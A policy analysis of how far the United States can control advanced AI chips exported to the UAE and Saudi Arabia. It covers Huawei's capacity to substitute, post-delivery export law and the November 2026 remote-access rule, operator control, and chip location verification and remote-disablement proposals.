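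| Measure | B300 compared with 950DT | Ascends needed | Share of all Ascends made in 2026 | Share of 950DTs made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation speed in FP4 | 6.75 times | About 236,000 | 16% | 74% |
| Memory speed | 2 times | 70,000 | 5% | 22% |

The table counts each GB300 as one processor. Nvidia also uses the name for a module with two processors. If GB300 means the module here, every figure in the last three columns would double.

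By the first measure, Huawei would have to divert almost a sixth of its annual output to one Saudi company. Matching the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE reportedly negotiated would take about 3.4 million Ascends a year, more than twice what Huawei makes. Huawei does much better by the second measure. A Gulf government that only wanted to run finished models for its own ministries might need few enough Ascends for Beijing to supply them as a political favor.

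These figures assume that both companies' chips reach their theoretical speed, and Huawei's probably fall further short, partly because of networking. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that each can communicate with all the others at full speed. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking many more of them, up to 8,192 in the system it plans to ship this year, but data traveling between distant chips shares connections that can become congested. The slowdown depends on the model and the software, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to determine it.

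The Ascends would probably also need more power. The 35,000 GB300s would draw about 68 MW. The 236,000 Ascends would stay within that only if each used less than 290 watts, including its share of the server. At 1 kilowatt each, which is an assumption and not a Huawei figure, they would draw 236 MW, more than the whole first phase of Stargate UAE. The Gulf can probably afford the electricity better than most places, but it would have to build far more substations and cooling for the same amount of computing.

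Cost would be a smaller obstacle than supply. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a Huawei 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300. The Chinese version would still cost more, around $4.7 billion instead of $1.4 billion, because it would need many more chips. Saudi Arabia could pay that if Huawei had the chips to sell.

### Has Huawei sold any Ascends to the Gulf?

Huawei has no confirmed sales of its Ascend chips in the Gulf. It tried for more than a year to sell them to customers there and in Southeast Asia but failed, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

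The best-documented offer in the wider region is to Egypt. In August 2026 Huawei bid to supply the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips, and the US State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). Together, the Ascends would match the calculation speed of only about 300 Nvidia B300s, but the sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascends for AI data centers outside China.

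American officials also warned that anyone using Huawei's AI chips without US approval could face legal penalties, according to 최's *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*. That warning should worry G42 and Humain more than Egypt, because they have far more American business to lose.

Huawei is still trying to sell AI hardware in the Gulf. It plans to present its large Ascend systems to regional customers on December 8, during the GITEX technology fair in Dubai, according to Gulf News' *Beyond chatbots*. The article reads like publicity and mentions no buyers.

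### The cost of switching software

Developers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. An ordinary Gulf customer would have less expertise than DeepSeek and probably less help from Huawei.

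How much work a chip does depends heavily on its software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text per chip with one program for running models as with another. A customer switching to Ascend chips would have to redo much of the software tuning, and until then the chips would do less work than their specifications suggest.

Switching is getting easier, though. DeepSeek has released tools that let developers use the same code on Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Xu expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT next year. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones to run the finished models. A Gulf buyer would probably have to divide its work the same way, so inference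 could move to Huawei well before training.

The main customers at the Gulf's largest planned sites, such as OpenAI at Stargate UAE, are American companies. They are unlikely to use Huawei chips, given the legal risk. If G42 or Humain switched to Huawei, it would have to replace its main customers as well as its hardware.

### What the Gulf companies promised

The 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42 pushed G42 to end its ties with Huawei and brought it an American board member, closer audits and the use of Microsoft's cloud platform, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). When the US approved chips for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE, it limited who may enter the building, barring staff from companies under US restrictions, among others.

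These commitments cover G42, not the whole Emirati state. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that sovereign funds such as Mubadala, a G42 shareholder, still invest in China.

Humain's commitments are harder to check, because the terms of export licenses are normally confidential. Whatever Humain has promised about Chinese equipment, the Saudi state still works with Huawei. Huawei Cloud has operated in the kingdom since September 2023. In January 2026 a spokesman for the Saudi data and AI authority named Huawei as a partner in data centers, cloud computing and AI training for staff, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia considers China key partner in AI, data computing sectors* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent announced investments in the kingdom in September, according to Warner's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

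Huawei's cloud business gives Riyadh an alternative for storage and ordinary computing, but it is not evidence of a large stock of AI chips there. If the Egyptian deal would be the first confirmed export of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, then nobody has confirmed any in Riyadh.

### Would an American refusal help China?

Egan argues that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage the growth of supply chains outside American control. There is some evidence of this in the Gulf. War on the Rocks reports that when the Biden administration added reporting requirements for foreign users of American clouds, some Gulf customers came to see Huawei's Riyadh cloud as the safer choice for urgent projects. However, it reports no documented wave of customers switching. Some may have used Huawei only to bargain for better American terms.

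There is stronger evidence from China, where export controls gave developers a reason to improve software for Ascend chips. Each improvement makes the chips easier to sell abroad. In August, Nvidia warned investors that its exclusion from most of the Chinese market was helping competitors win customers and developers, according to Huxiu. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the new DeepSeek tools suggest that it is right.

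Still, a refusal can push the Gulf toward Chinese chips only if China has chips to deliver, and it will have few through at least 2028. A government that lost American supply in 2027 could get a showcase cluster from Huawei and perhaps enough chips for its own ministries, but not enough to fill a gigawatt campus. The threat to turn to China therefore depends mainly on American fears, which are considerable if 2,008 chips for Egypt were enough to get the State Department working on a rival bid.

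By 2030, a shortage of chips might no longer prevent Huawei from replacing 35,000 GB300s. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, up from 880,000 in 2026. Replacing the GB300s would then take only about 1% of its output. Nvidia would still be far ahead, and the Gulf would probably want many more chips by then.

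### What open models change

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), a strategy built on chips may struggle to counter cheap and capable Chinese models of this kind. Soliman also counts open models among the sources of the Gulf's growing autonomy.

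Open models make the Gulf less dependent on American developers. If OpenAI withdrew its service, the operator of a data center in Abu Dhabi could load a downloaded open model and keep serving local users. The model's developer could not take that copy back, though it could stop publishing new versions. The strongest American models could not be used this way because their developers keep the weights private.

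A downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and in the Gulf those are almost always American. Open models make those chips more valuable to the host, because the chips would remain useful after an American developer had left. Open models also help the host get more out of a fixed stock of chips. Egan cites research showing that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a site cut off from new chips could after two years train a model of the same ability with an eighth of the computing, but its competitors would have the same methods and newer chips.

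Open models could also ease a move to Huawei. DeepSeek plans to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips at large scale, so a Gulf ministry could copy a working combination of Chinese chips and software instead of adapting programs written for Nvidia. The ministry would still have to wait until Huawei had chips to spare.

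## What hold do American law and companies keep after delivery?

American law still applies to a chip after it reaches the Gulf. Washington can forbid the owner to resell the chip, move it to another country or use it for certain customers. It has few ways to enforce such a ban inside a foreign data center, so it relies mostly on the owner's need for more chips, software and repairs. An American company that runs a data center has more direct control, because its staff hold the passwords.

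### What the law covers after delivery

The EAR apply to an advanced chip wherever it is. Building it into a foreign-made server does not end this, as National Law Review notes. After delivery, the owner may need a license in four situations:

- **Reexport:** the chip moves from one foreign country to another. Sending it from Abu Dhabi to Riyadh would generally need a license, because Saudi Arabia is still in Country Group D:4.
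- **In-country transfer:** the chip gets a new user or a new use inside the same country.
- **Restricted end user:** the chip goes to a company on the Entity List, for example, or to one headquartered in China, even if that company's data center is in the Gulf.
- **Restricted end use:** the chip serves a purpose that BIS restricts, such as certain weapons work.

An in-country transfer can happen without anything being moved. If Oracle handed some of its servers at Stargate UAE to another company in the same hall, the handover would need a license unless the new user was an approved entity.

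If an Emirati ministry seized Microsoft's chips, it would apparently not need a license to receive them, because Emirati government agencies are approved entities. A state-owned corporation such as Mubadala would need one, as would any new user in Saudi Arabia. Washington could still respond to a ministry's seizure, because approval does not override the controls on end users and end uses, as the July rule in the Federal Register states. BIS could also change the list of approved entities.

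When BIS licenses a chip export, it can attach conditions that apply after delivery. Humain's chips and those that G42 bought under its 2025 approval are licensed, so they can carry such conditions. Chips that G42 imports under the July 2026 rule need no license, so they carry no license conditions. The rule therefore weakened Washington's legal hold on chips after delivery as well as before it.

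If G42's approval lapses in April 2027, the company can probably keep running the chips it already has. The license requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers, and a company that keeps using its own machines for the same purpose is doing none of these.

BIS has so far been careful about chips already in use. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that Chinese-headquartered companies need a license for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. It added that bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice from BIS". The assurance covers only operators who otherwise follow the EAR, and its wording suggests BIS believes it could order them to stop.

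### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

For several years Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Partly for this reason, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

BIS moved to close this route by adding section 744.24 to the EAR, effective November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. The group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule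 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of computing power that US export rules use. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 TPP. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s:

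12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. The B300 processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems performs 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or 54,000 TPP, so about 222 of them, just over three racks of 72, would reach it. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could hold about 103,000 such chips, so Stargate UAE could rent only about 0.2% of that capacity to Chinese companies before the requirement applied.

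Splitting work between buildings would do little to help restricted companies avoid the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the computing they receive across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. Using a middleman would not help either, because the rule also covers a customer from another country who uses rented chips to train models for a Chinese company.

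The rule applies to American operators such as Microsoft in Abu Dhabi as much as to G42. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance, which has announced investments in Saudi Arabia, could therefore use the exception to rent chips there for choosing which videos to show its users, but not for training or running a chatbot.

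### What happens when the customers change

The November rule can apply to chips that an operator has already installed. Suppose G42 imports 1,000 GB300-class chips to serve Emirati hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer. Although the chips stay in the same racks and G42 still owns them, BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, for which G42 would need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

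Suppliers that deliver chips without a license must also tell the recipient that a later switch to restricted customers would need BIS's permission. An operator that received this notice could hardly claim not to have known about the requirement.

Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus using the supply of new chips to control how operators use the chips they already have. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it remains unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

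### Did the November rule add a restriction on the UAE?

Law firms describe the rule's effect on the UAE differently. Holland & Knight lists the country among the destinations with a new license requirement. WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and National Law Review mention only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The text of the July rule largely explains the difference. BIS had named the UAE in the regulation only for less powerful advanced chips. For the most powerful ones, it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. When BIS abolished that requirement in November, it needed a new UAE provision to keep the restriction in force.

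So the provision that Holland & Knight calls new probably continues a restriction that companies in the UAE already faced. The change for them is the limit on Chinese customers.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

The main legal objection to the November rule is that export law covers goods, software and technology, whereas renting out a computer is a service. BIS used to take this view. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that a cloud company "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit authority over remote access to chips. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

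BIS bases its position on its authority over the chips. The Export Control Reform Act lets it regulate in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, and BIS counts a change of use as a transfer. This argument is strong when a supplier delivers new chips to a data center that already has too many Chinese customers, because the supplier is clearly exporting something, but weaker when an operator only signs a new customer. According to WilmerHale, the rule also does not identify the existing prohibition that the licenses for current services would lift.

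BIS also argues that part of the ban dates from 2023, when it began requiring a license for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says this wording always covered a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves.

This claim about the past is hard to believe. In 2023 BIS wrote that it was "concerned" about Chinese companies renting computing power and was still considering how to respond, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025). It would have had little reason to write that if it had just banned the practice. Even on BIS's reading, the old limit was much looser. A Chinese customer at the first phase of Stargate UAE would have needed more than 51,000 GB300-class chips to reach half the capacity, compared with about 222 to reach the new threshold.

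A Gulf operator would gain little from winning this argument in court. Even if a judge struck down the control on services, BIS could refuse to license the operator's next shipment. G42 and Humain both want far more chips than they have, so they will probably comply.

Gulf governments have reason to worry about the precedent even if their data centers have no Chinese customers. If BIS can prohibit an ordinary use of chips that are already installed, it could try to prohibit other uses, such as work for a particular ministry.

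### Who checks what the chips are doing?

BIS has an "Export Control Officer presence" of unspecified size in the UAE, according to the July rule. The officers work with Emirati authorities to keep sensitive American goods from being diverted. An officer who visits a data center can count the racks and compare the serial numbers with shipping records. Finding out who rents the chips would require customer contracts and usage logs, and someone would then have to trace the customers' owners.

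In 2024 the US government designed a program that would have given it some of this information. Data centers could become "validated end users" and receive chips under a general authorization. In return they had to disclose their current and potential customers, report regularly and accept on-site inspections by US officials, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The November rule removed the later data center version of this program. The UAE's approved entities now get chips without a license, and the July rule did not impose similar inspections on them.

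The November rule puts much of the checking on suppliers instead. A company such as Nvidia must find out how a foreign data center screens its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data center will not or cannot answer, the supplier must assume there is a problem and resolve it before shipping. This gives operators a strong reason to cooperate while they are still buying. The rule works less well once they stop, and the supplier still depends largely on records that the data center provides.

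It is also uncertain how keen BIS will be to enforce the rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

Penalties tend to come years after the offense. The American company Applied Materials illegally shipped about $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China in 2021 and 2022. BIS announced a $252 million penalty in February 2026, twice the value of the goods and the maximum the law allows. Bosch made illegal shipments to Huawei from 2020 to 2024 and settled in June 2026.

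A similar penalty for misusing 35,000 GB300s could reach about $2.8 billion, twice the roughly $1.4 billion the chips would be worth at the price Epoch AI assumes. Washington could collect more easily from a company with property in the United States, and G42 has some through Core42's American data centers.

### Cutting off an operator's suppliers

An Entity List designation can damage an operating data center more than a fine, because it can restrict services as well as hardware. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) warns that cloud hosting, software deployment and remote support may need authorization when they give a restricted customer access to controlled technology. Long-term maintenance contracts can also require licenses.

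K&L Gates discusses a suspended rule that would extend the restrictions on a listed company to companies it owns at least half of. If the suspension ends, listing G42 would also restrict its majority-owned subsidiaries.

Friendly relations between governments do not protect companies from being put on the Entity List. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 29 entries in October 2025, one of them in the UAE, five months after the AI agreement with Abu Dhabi. The Vanguard USA reports that the November 2026 rule also mentions Entity List designations and import restrictions as possible responses to countries that tolerate evasion.

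American restrictions can apply to machines already abroad, as they have with aircraft. BIS kept a list of aircraft that nobody could lawfully maintain or repair without its permission, including eight operated by Belavia, the Belarusian state airline. In September 2025 it took those eight off the list and issued a letter that allowed their maintenance and most of their international flights. The United States had made the aircraft harder to use without seizing them, and it could ease the restriction when its policy changed.

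A data center would be less vulnerable to American pressure than an airline. Aircraft need frequent maintenance, and an international airline has to land in countries that may cooperate with Washington. A data center stays in one place and can keep running when some of its chips fail. Without support, it would become less reliable and secure over time, but it probably would not close within weeks.

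An older BIS control covers certain computers and components for operating, installing, maintaining or repairing supercomputers in China. BIS could write a similar rule for a data center in the Gulf. The rule would block parts that depend on American technology, but the operator could still use spares in storage or take parts from idle servers.

All these measures punish the operator or make its work harder, but none physically stops a running machine, so a host government that accepted the consequences could keep its data centers on for some time.

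### What an American operator can do

An American cloud company can act much faster because it runs the system. Its administrators create user accounts, install software and decide which jobs run on which machines. They can usually do this from another country, so they could lock out customers within minutes.

The usual division of work looks like this, although contracts can change it:

| | American cloud company runs the site | G42 or Humain runs the site |
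|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | The American company | The Gulf company |
| Software updates | The American company installs them | Suppliers, many of them American, provide them; the Gulf company installs them |
| Support and repairs | The American company and its contractors | The Gulf company, with help from suppliers |
| Private model weights | The developer decides whether to store them there | The developer decides whether to trust the Gulf company with them |
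| If the Americans withdrew | Service could stop the same day | Service would continue, with fewer updates and less support |

Stargate UAE has features of both kinds of site. G42 is building it and probably owns the chips, while OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate the servers. If the two American companies hold the administrator accounts, G42 could not readily use the servers without their help, even if it owns them. The May 2025 agreement includes plans for a similar division of work across the whole UAE-US AI Campus.

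In Saudi Arabia, Humain sells cloud services from its own systems, so it probably needs less American help from day to day. But it depends on a license that Washington can revoke. Washington therefore has a stronger legal hold over Humain's chips than over those at Stargate UAE, where American companies will have more practical control.

### How much foreign computing do American companies run?

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) give the broadest estimate in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, including planned ones. They used an AI search tool to find sources, checked the information by hand and recorded who operated each project. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only sold chips or lent money.

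American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of total investment by value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the shares were 27% and 56%. The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power because most projects do not publish how many chips they have.

They then estimated how much of the world's computing the US government could reach through its own territory or its companies. Another research group had put 54% of the world's capacity inside the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives:

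0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The resulting 76% is a rough estimate. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, so the American share could be higher. But they had little information about Chinese data centers, which would make the estimate too high. They also searched specifically for "sovereign" computing projects and may have missed ordinary commercial ones.

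The study's data end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and Humain existed, so they cannot show who runs most computing in the Gulf today. Saudi Arabia was already one of only five countries where the researchers found both American and Chinese operators, and the American ones had the larger share of investment.

### When American and local law conflict

Richardson and colleagues base their legal argument on two principles of international law. The territorial principle gives a country authority over what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Abu Dhabi can therefore give orders to a Microsoft data center in the emirate, and Washington can too because Microsoft is American.

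If the two governments' orders conflict, the result depends on which one can make the company obey. Washington can punish the company at home, where it has most of its business. The host can punish its local staff and subsidiary, or take control of the building. Engineers in the United States could probably shut the data center down before anyone in Abu Dhabi could stop them, but the company might then lose its investment there. Customers in other countries would also learn that Washington could cut them off the same way, which gives the company a reason to resist such an order. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate many of these claims with host countries.

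Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data to the government even when they store it abroad. The American law, the CLOUD Act, could help Washington find out what a customer is doing in a Gulf data center. But access to data would not by itself let Washington shut down the service, and the host government may have conflicting rules about releasing the data.

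Washington could also weaken its own position by restricting American companies that run data centers abroad. President Trump has recently talked about possible restrictions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though it is unclear what policy might follow. If Microsoft and Oracle had to leave the Gulf, local companies would probably take over more of the work. Washington would still control the supply of new chips, but it would lose the companies best placed to shut down the chips already installed there.

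### Who decides where model weights go?

The United States no longer has a specific export control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule created one in January 2025 for certain advanced models with private weights. According to Mondaq, the rule also used this control to limit rented computing, by presuming that some cloud services for Chinese AI developers would lead to an illegal export of weights. The Trump administration never enforced the control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. BIS now regulates rented computing by controlling how the chips are used.

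So OpenAI, for example, does not need a license under that control to store its best model in Abu Dhabi. Other restrictions still apply, including those on dealings with listed companies, but whether to send weights to the Gulf is now mainly the developer's decision.

A developer can also serve Gulf users from data centers elsewhere, though responses will be slightly slower. It could then end the service without leaving a copy of the model in the Gulf. If it stores the weights at a Gulf site for faster responses or to satisfy local data rules, it can later delete them, provided it still controls the machines. An export license could have required the developer to encrypt the weights or limit access to them. Without one, the developer and its cloud provider have to agree on those protections themselves.

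## Can installed chips be located or switched off remotely?

Nvidia can tell which country its recent AI chips are in if the operator runs Nvidia's monitoring software. No public evidence shows that Nvidia or the US government can switch the chips off remotely. Locating a chip, seeing what it is doing and switching it off are separate capabilities, although people often discuss chip tracking and "kill switches" as if they were one technology.

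| Ability | In shipped products | Prototypes | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing where a chip is | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can identify the country | Timing checks on Nvidia's H100; identification by hardware "fingerprint" | A legal requirement for exported AI chips |
| Knowing what it is doing | Readings of workload, power and temperature; cloud companies' own records | Software that recognizes AI training | Tamper-resistant meters that count calculations |
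| Stopping it | Account controls, which the operator holds | None made public for AI chips | Chips that stop unless someone renews their authorization |

### Locating a chip by timing a signal

A chip could simply report its own position, but a smuggler could falsify the report. Timing a signal is harder to fake, because no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual design, which relies on "landmark" servers at known locations. For a chip in Abu Dhabi it would work like this:

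1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. The server converts half of that time into a distance.

Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fiber. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way:

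200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and both the network and the chip add delay. An owner who slows the reply only widens the area where the chip could be. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that an unusually large area would itself be a warning sign.

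The method is cheap. Brass and Aarne set it out in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They estimated that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### What a timing check could show in Abu Dhabi

If a server in Abu Dhabi queries a chip in China, the reply will take at least 24 milliseconds by fiber, because the nearest part of China is about 2,400 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in China. The chip could still be in Riyadh, about 780 km away, or in southern Iran, whose coast is about 230 km away. To rule out Iran, the reply would have to arrive within about 2.3 milliseconds, including the time the chip needs to sign it. That requires a server in or very near Abu Dhabi, and Washington would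 have to trust that server even though the host government could gain access to it.

Timing checks cannot reliably distinguish between buildings in the same city, and they do not show who owns or uses a chip. If the Emirati government seized the servers at Stargate UAE without moving them, the chips would still pass every location check. Location verification therefore helps Washington much more against smugglers than against a host government.

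Inspections could reveal more than timing checks, but inspectors need the host's permission to enter. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded in 2026 that timing checks are more cost-effective, and that the best system would probably combine them with a few inspections.

### Nvidia's location software

An Nvidia official described the company's chip-location software in December 2025, before its release. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software would use security functions built into the chips and estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia told Wccftech that the software could indicate the country where a chip was operating and that customers could choose whether to install it.

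On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made its software, by then called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for certain overseas "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing), according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software will verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips worldwide, which is about as many as the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could hold.

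Core42 and Humain seem to fit the description of a neocloud. Oracle probably does not, so the requirement may not apply to the servers it is due to operate at Stargate UAE. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia's most obvious sanction would be to stop selling to the customer, which the US government can already make it do.

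### What Nvidia can learn about a chip's work

According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence also collects telemetry, or automatic readings, on how busy each chip is, how much power it draws, how hot it gets and which errors occur. On Blackwell chips, including the GB300, and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the software can also check daily whether anyone has tampered with the chip's configuration.

Telemetry shows that a chip is in heavy use, but not which customer is using it. A chip training a model for an Emirati hospital could produce much the same readings as one training a model for a Chinese developer. Ansari reports that researchers have built software that recognizes AI training with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Even perfect software of this kind could not identify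 the Chinese customers that the November 2026 rule on rented computing restricts.

Engineers may eventually build chips that can prove how they have been used without revealing the customer's data. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area that could support such proofs. But according to Ansari, the technology does not yet work across many chips at once, and a large training run needs thousands.

Another proposal is a meter that counts a chip's calculations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that governance-grade meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if chipmakers began now, the meters would become widespread around 2032 at the earliest.

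### How a remote switch would work

A host country that controlled the network could block an "off" command before it reached the chip. Most proposals avoid this problem by making the chip depend on regular permission to run. The chip would hold a limited allowance of time or calculations. Before the allowance ran out, the chipmaker or a government would send a digitally signed renewal. Without a valid renewal, the chip would slow down or stop, so the host could not keep it running for long by disconnecting the data center.

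The length of each authorization determines how quickly such a switch would work. If authorizations lasted 30 days and the chips had just renewed theirs, the host would have about a month of computing left. If they lasted a day, the chips would stop within a day, but they would also stop if the network failed for longer than that, as it might in a war.

Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and needs its own valid authorization. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the system would use 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In a design from the research organization RAND, a chip without a valid license would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock by license,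 but that licensing system was not built to withstand a hostile government.

Petrie's switch would have to be designed into a chip's circuitry before manufacture, so it could not be added to chips already in the Gulf. New designs also take years to replace old ones.

Nvidia has some influence over installed chips because it updates their drivers, which let a computer's operating system use the chip, and their firmware, which runs on the chip itself. An Entity List designation might lead Nvidia to withdraw support, including these updates. The installed versions would normally keep working, but they would gradually have trouble running new AI software.

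In principle Nvidia could write an update that disabled chips, but an operator in a dispute with Washington would have good reason not to install it. Fleet Intelligence does not give Nvidia another way to disable them. Nvidia says the part installed on customers' machines can only read data, and it publishes the code so customers can check.

### How close these technologies are

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of 20 ways of governing AI hardware. Those rated "currently deployable" have a production system or working prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear way to build them.

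| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Recognizing AI training | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term against one that hides its work |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strongly tamper-resistant hardware |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
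| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

Ansari based the ratings on published research rather than new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari rated locating chips as a near-term capability, but Nvidia's software can already do it, at least when the customer cooperates. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many countries would refuse to let one government hold such power over their computers, and that rating still looks right.

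A host with physical possession of the chips could resist many of these measures, given enough time and expertise. Location checks may also be vulnerable. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could compromise the keys that chips use to identify themselves. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype identified up to 100% of chips correctly in small tests.

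Ansari argues that governance hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because nobody can prevent tampering entirely. Washington would then learn of tampering in the Gulf and could stop the next shipment, but the chips already there might keep running.

### What Congress is about to require

Congress is close to making chip tracking mandatory. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval leaders needed to add it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

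Eastland's sources said the final text had changed only slightly. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a detailed version from June, gives the Commerce Department one year to issue a final rule. The department could accept timing checks, on-site audits or declarations by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. It could vary the requirements by region and company, and keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that an earlier version would cost the government $12 million through 2031.

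The June text does not direct the department to require anything that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. But the clause does not forbid such mechanisms, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers. The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use". A later administration could try to build on that.

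If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the final rule will be due in December 2027. The tracking requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip. It probably wouldn't cover chips that G42 imports before the rule takes effect unless they were later transferred, although the department would have separate authority to verify their location. At Stargate UAE, Oracle might be able to make the necessary declarations, but only if it also controlled the repair and disposal of chips that G42 probably owns.

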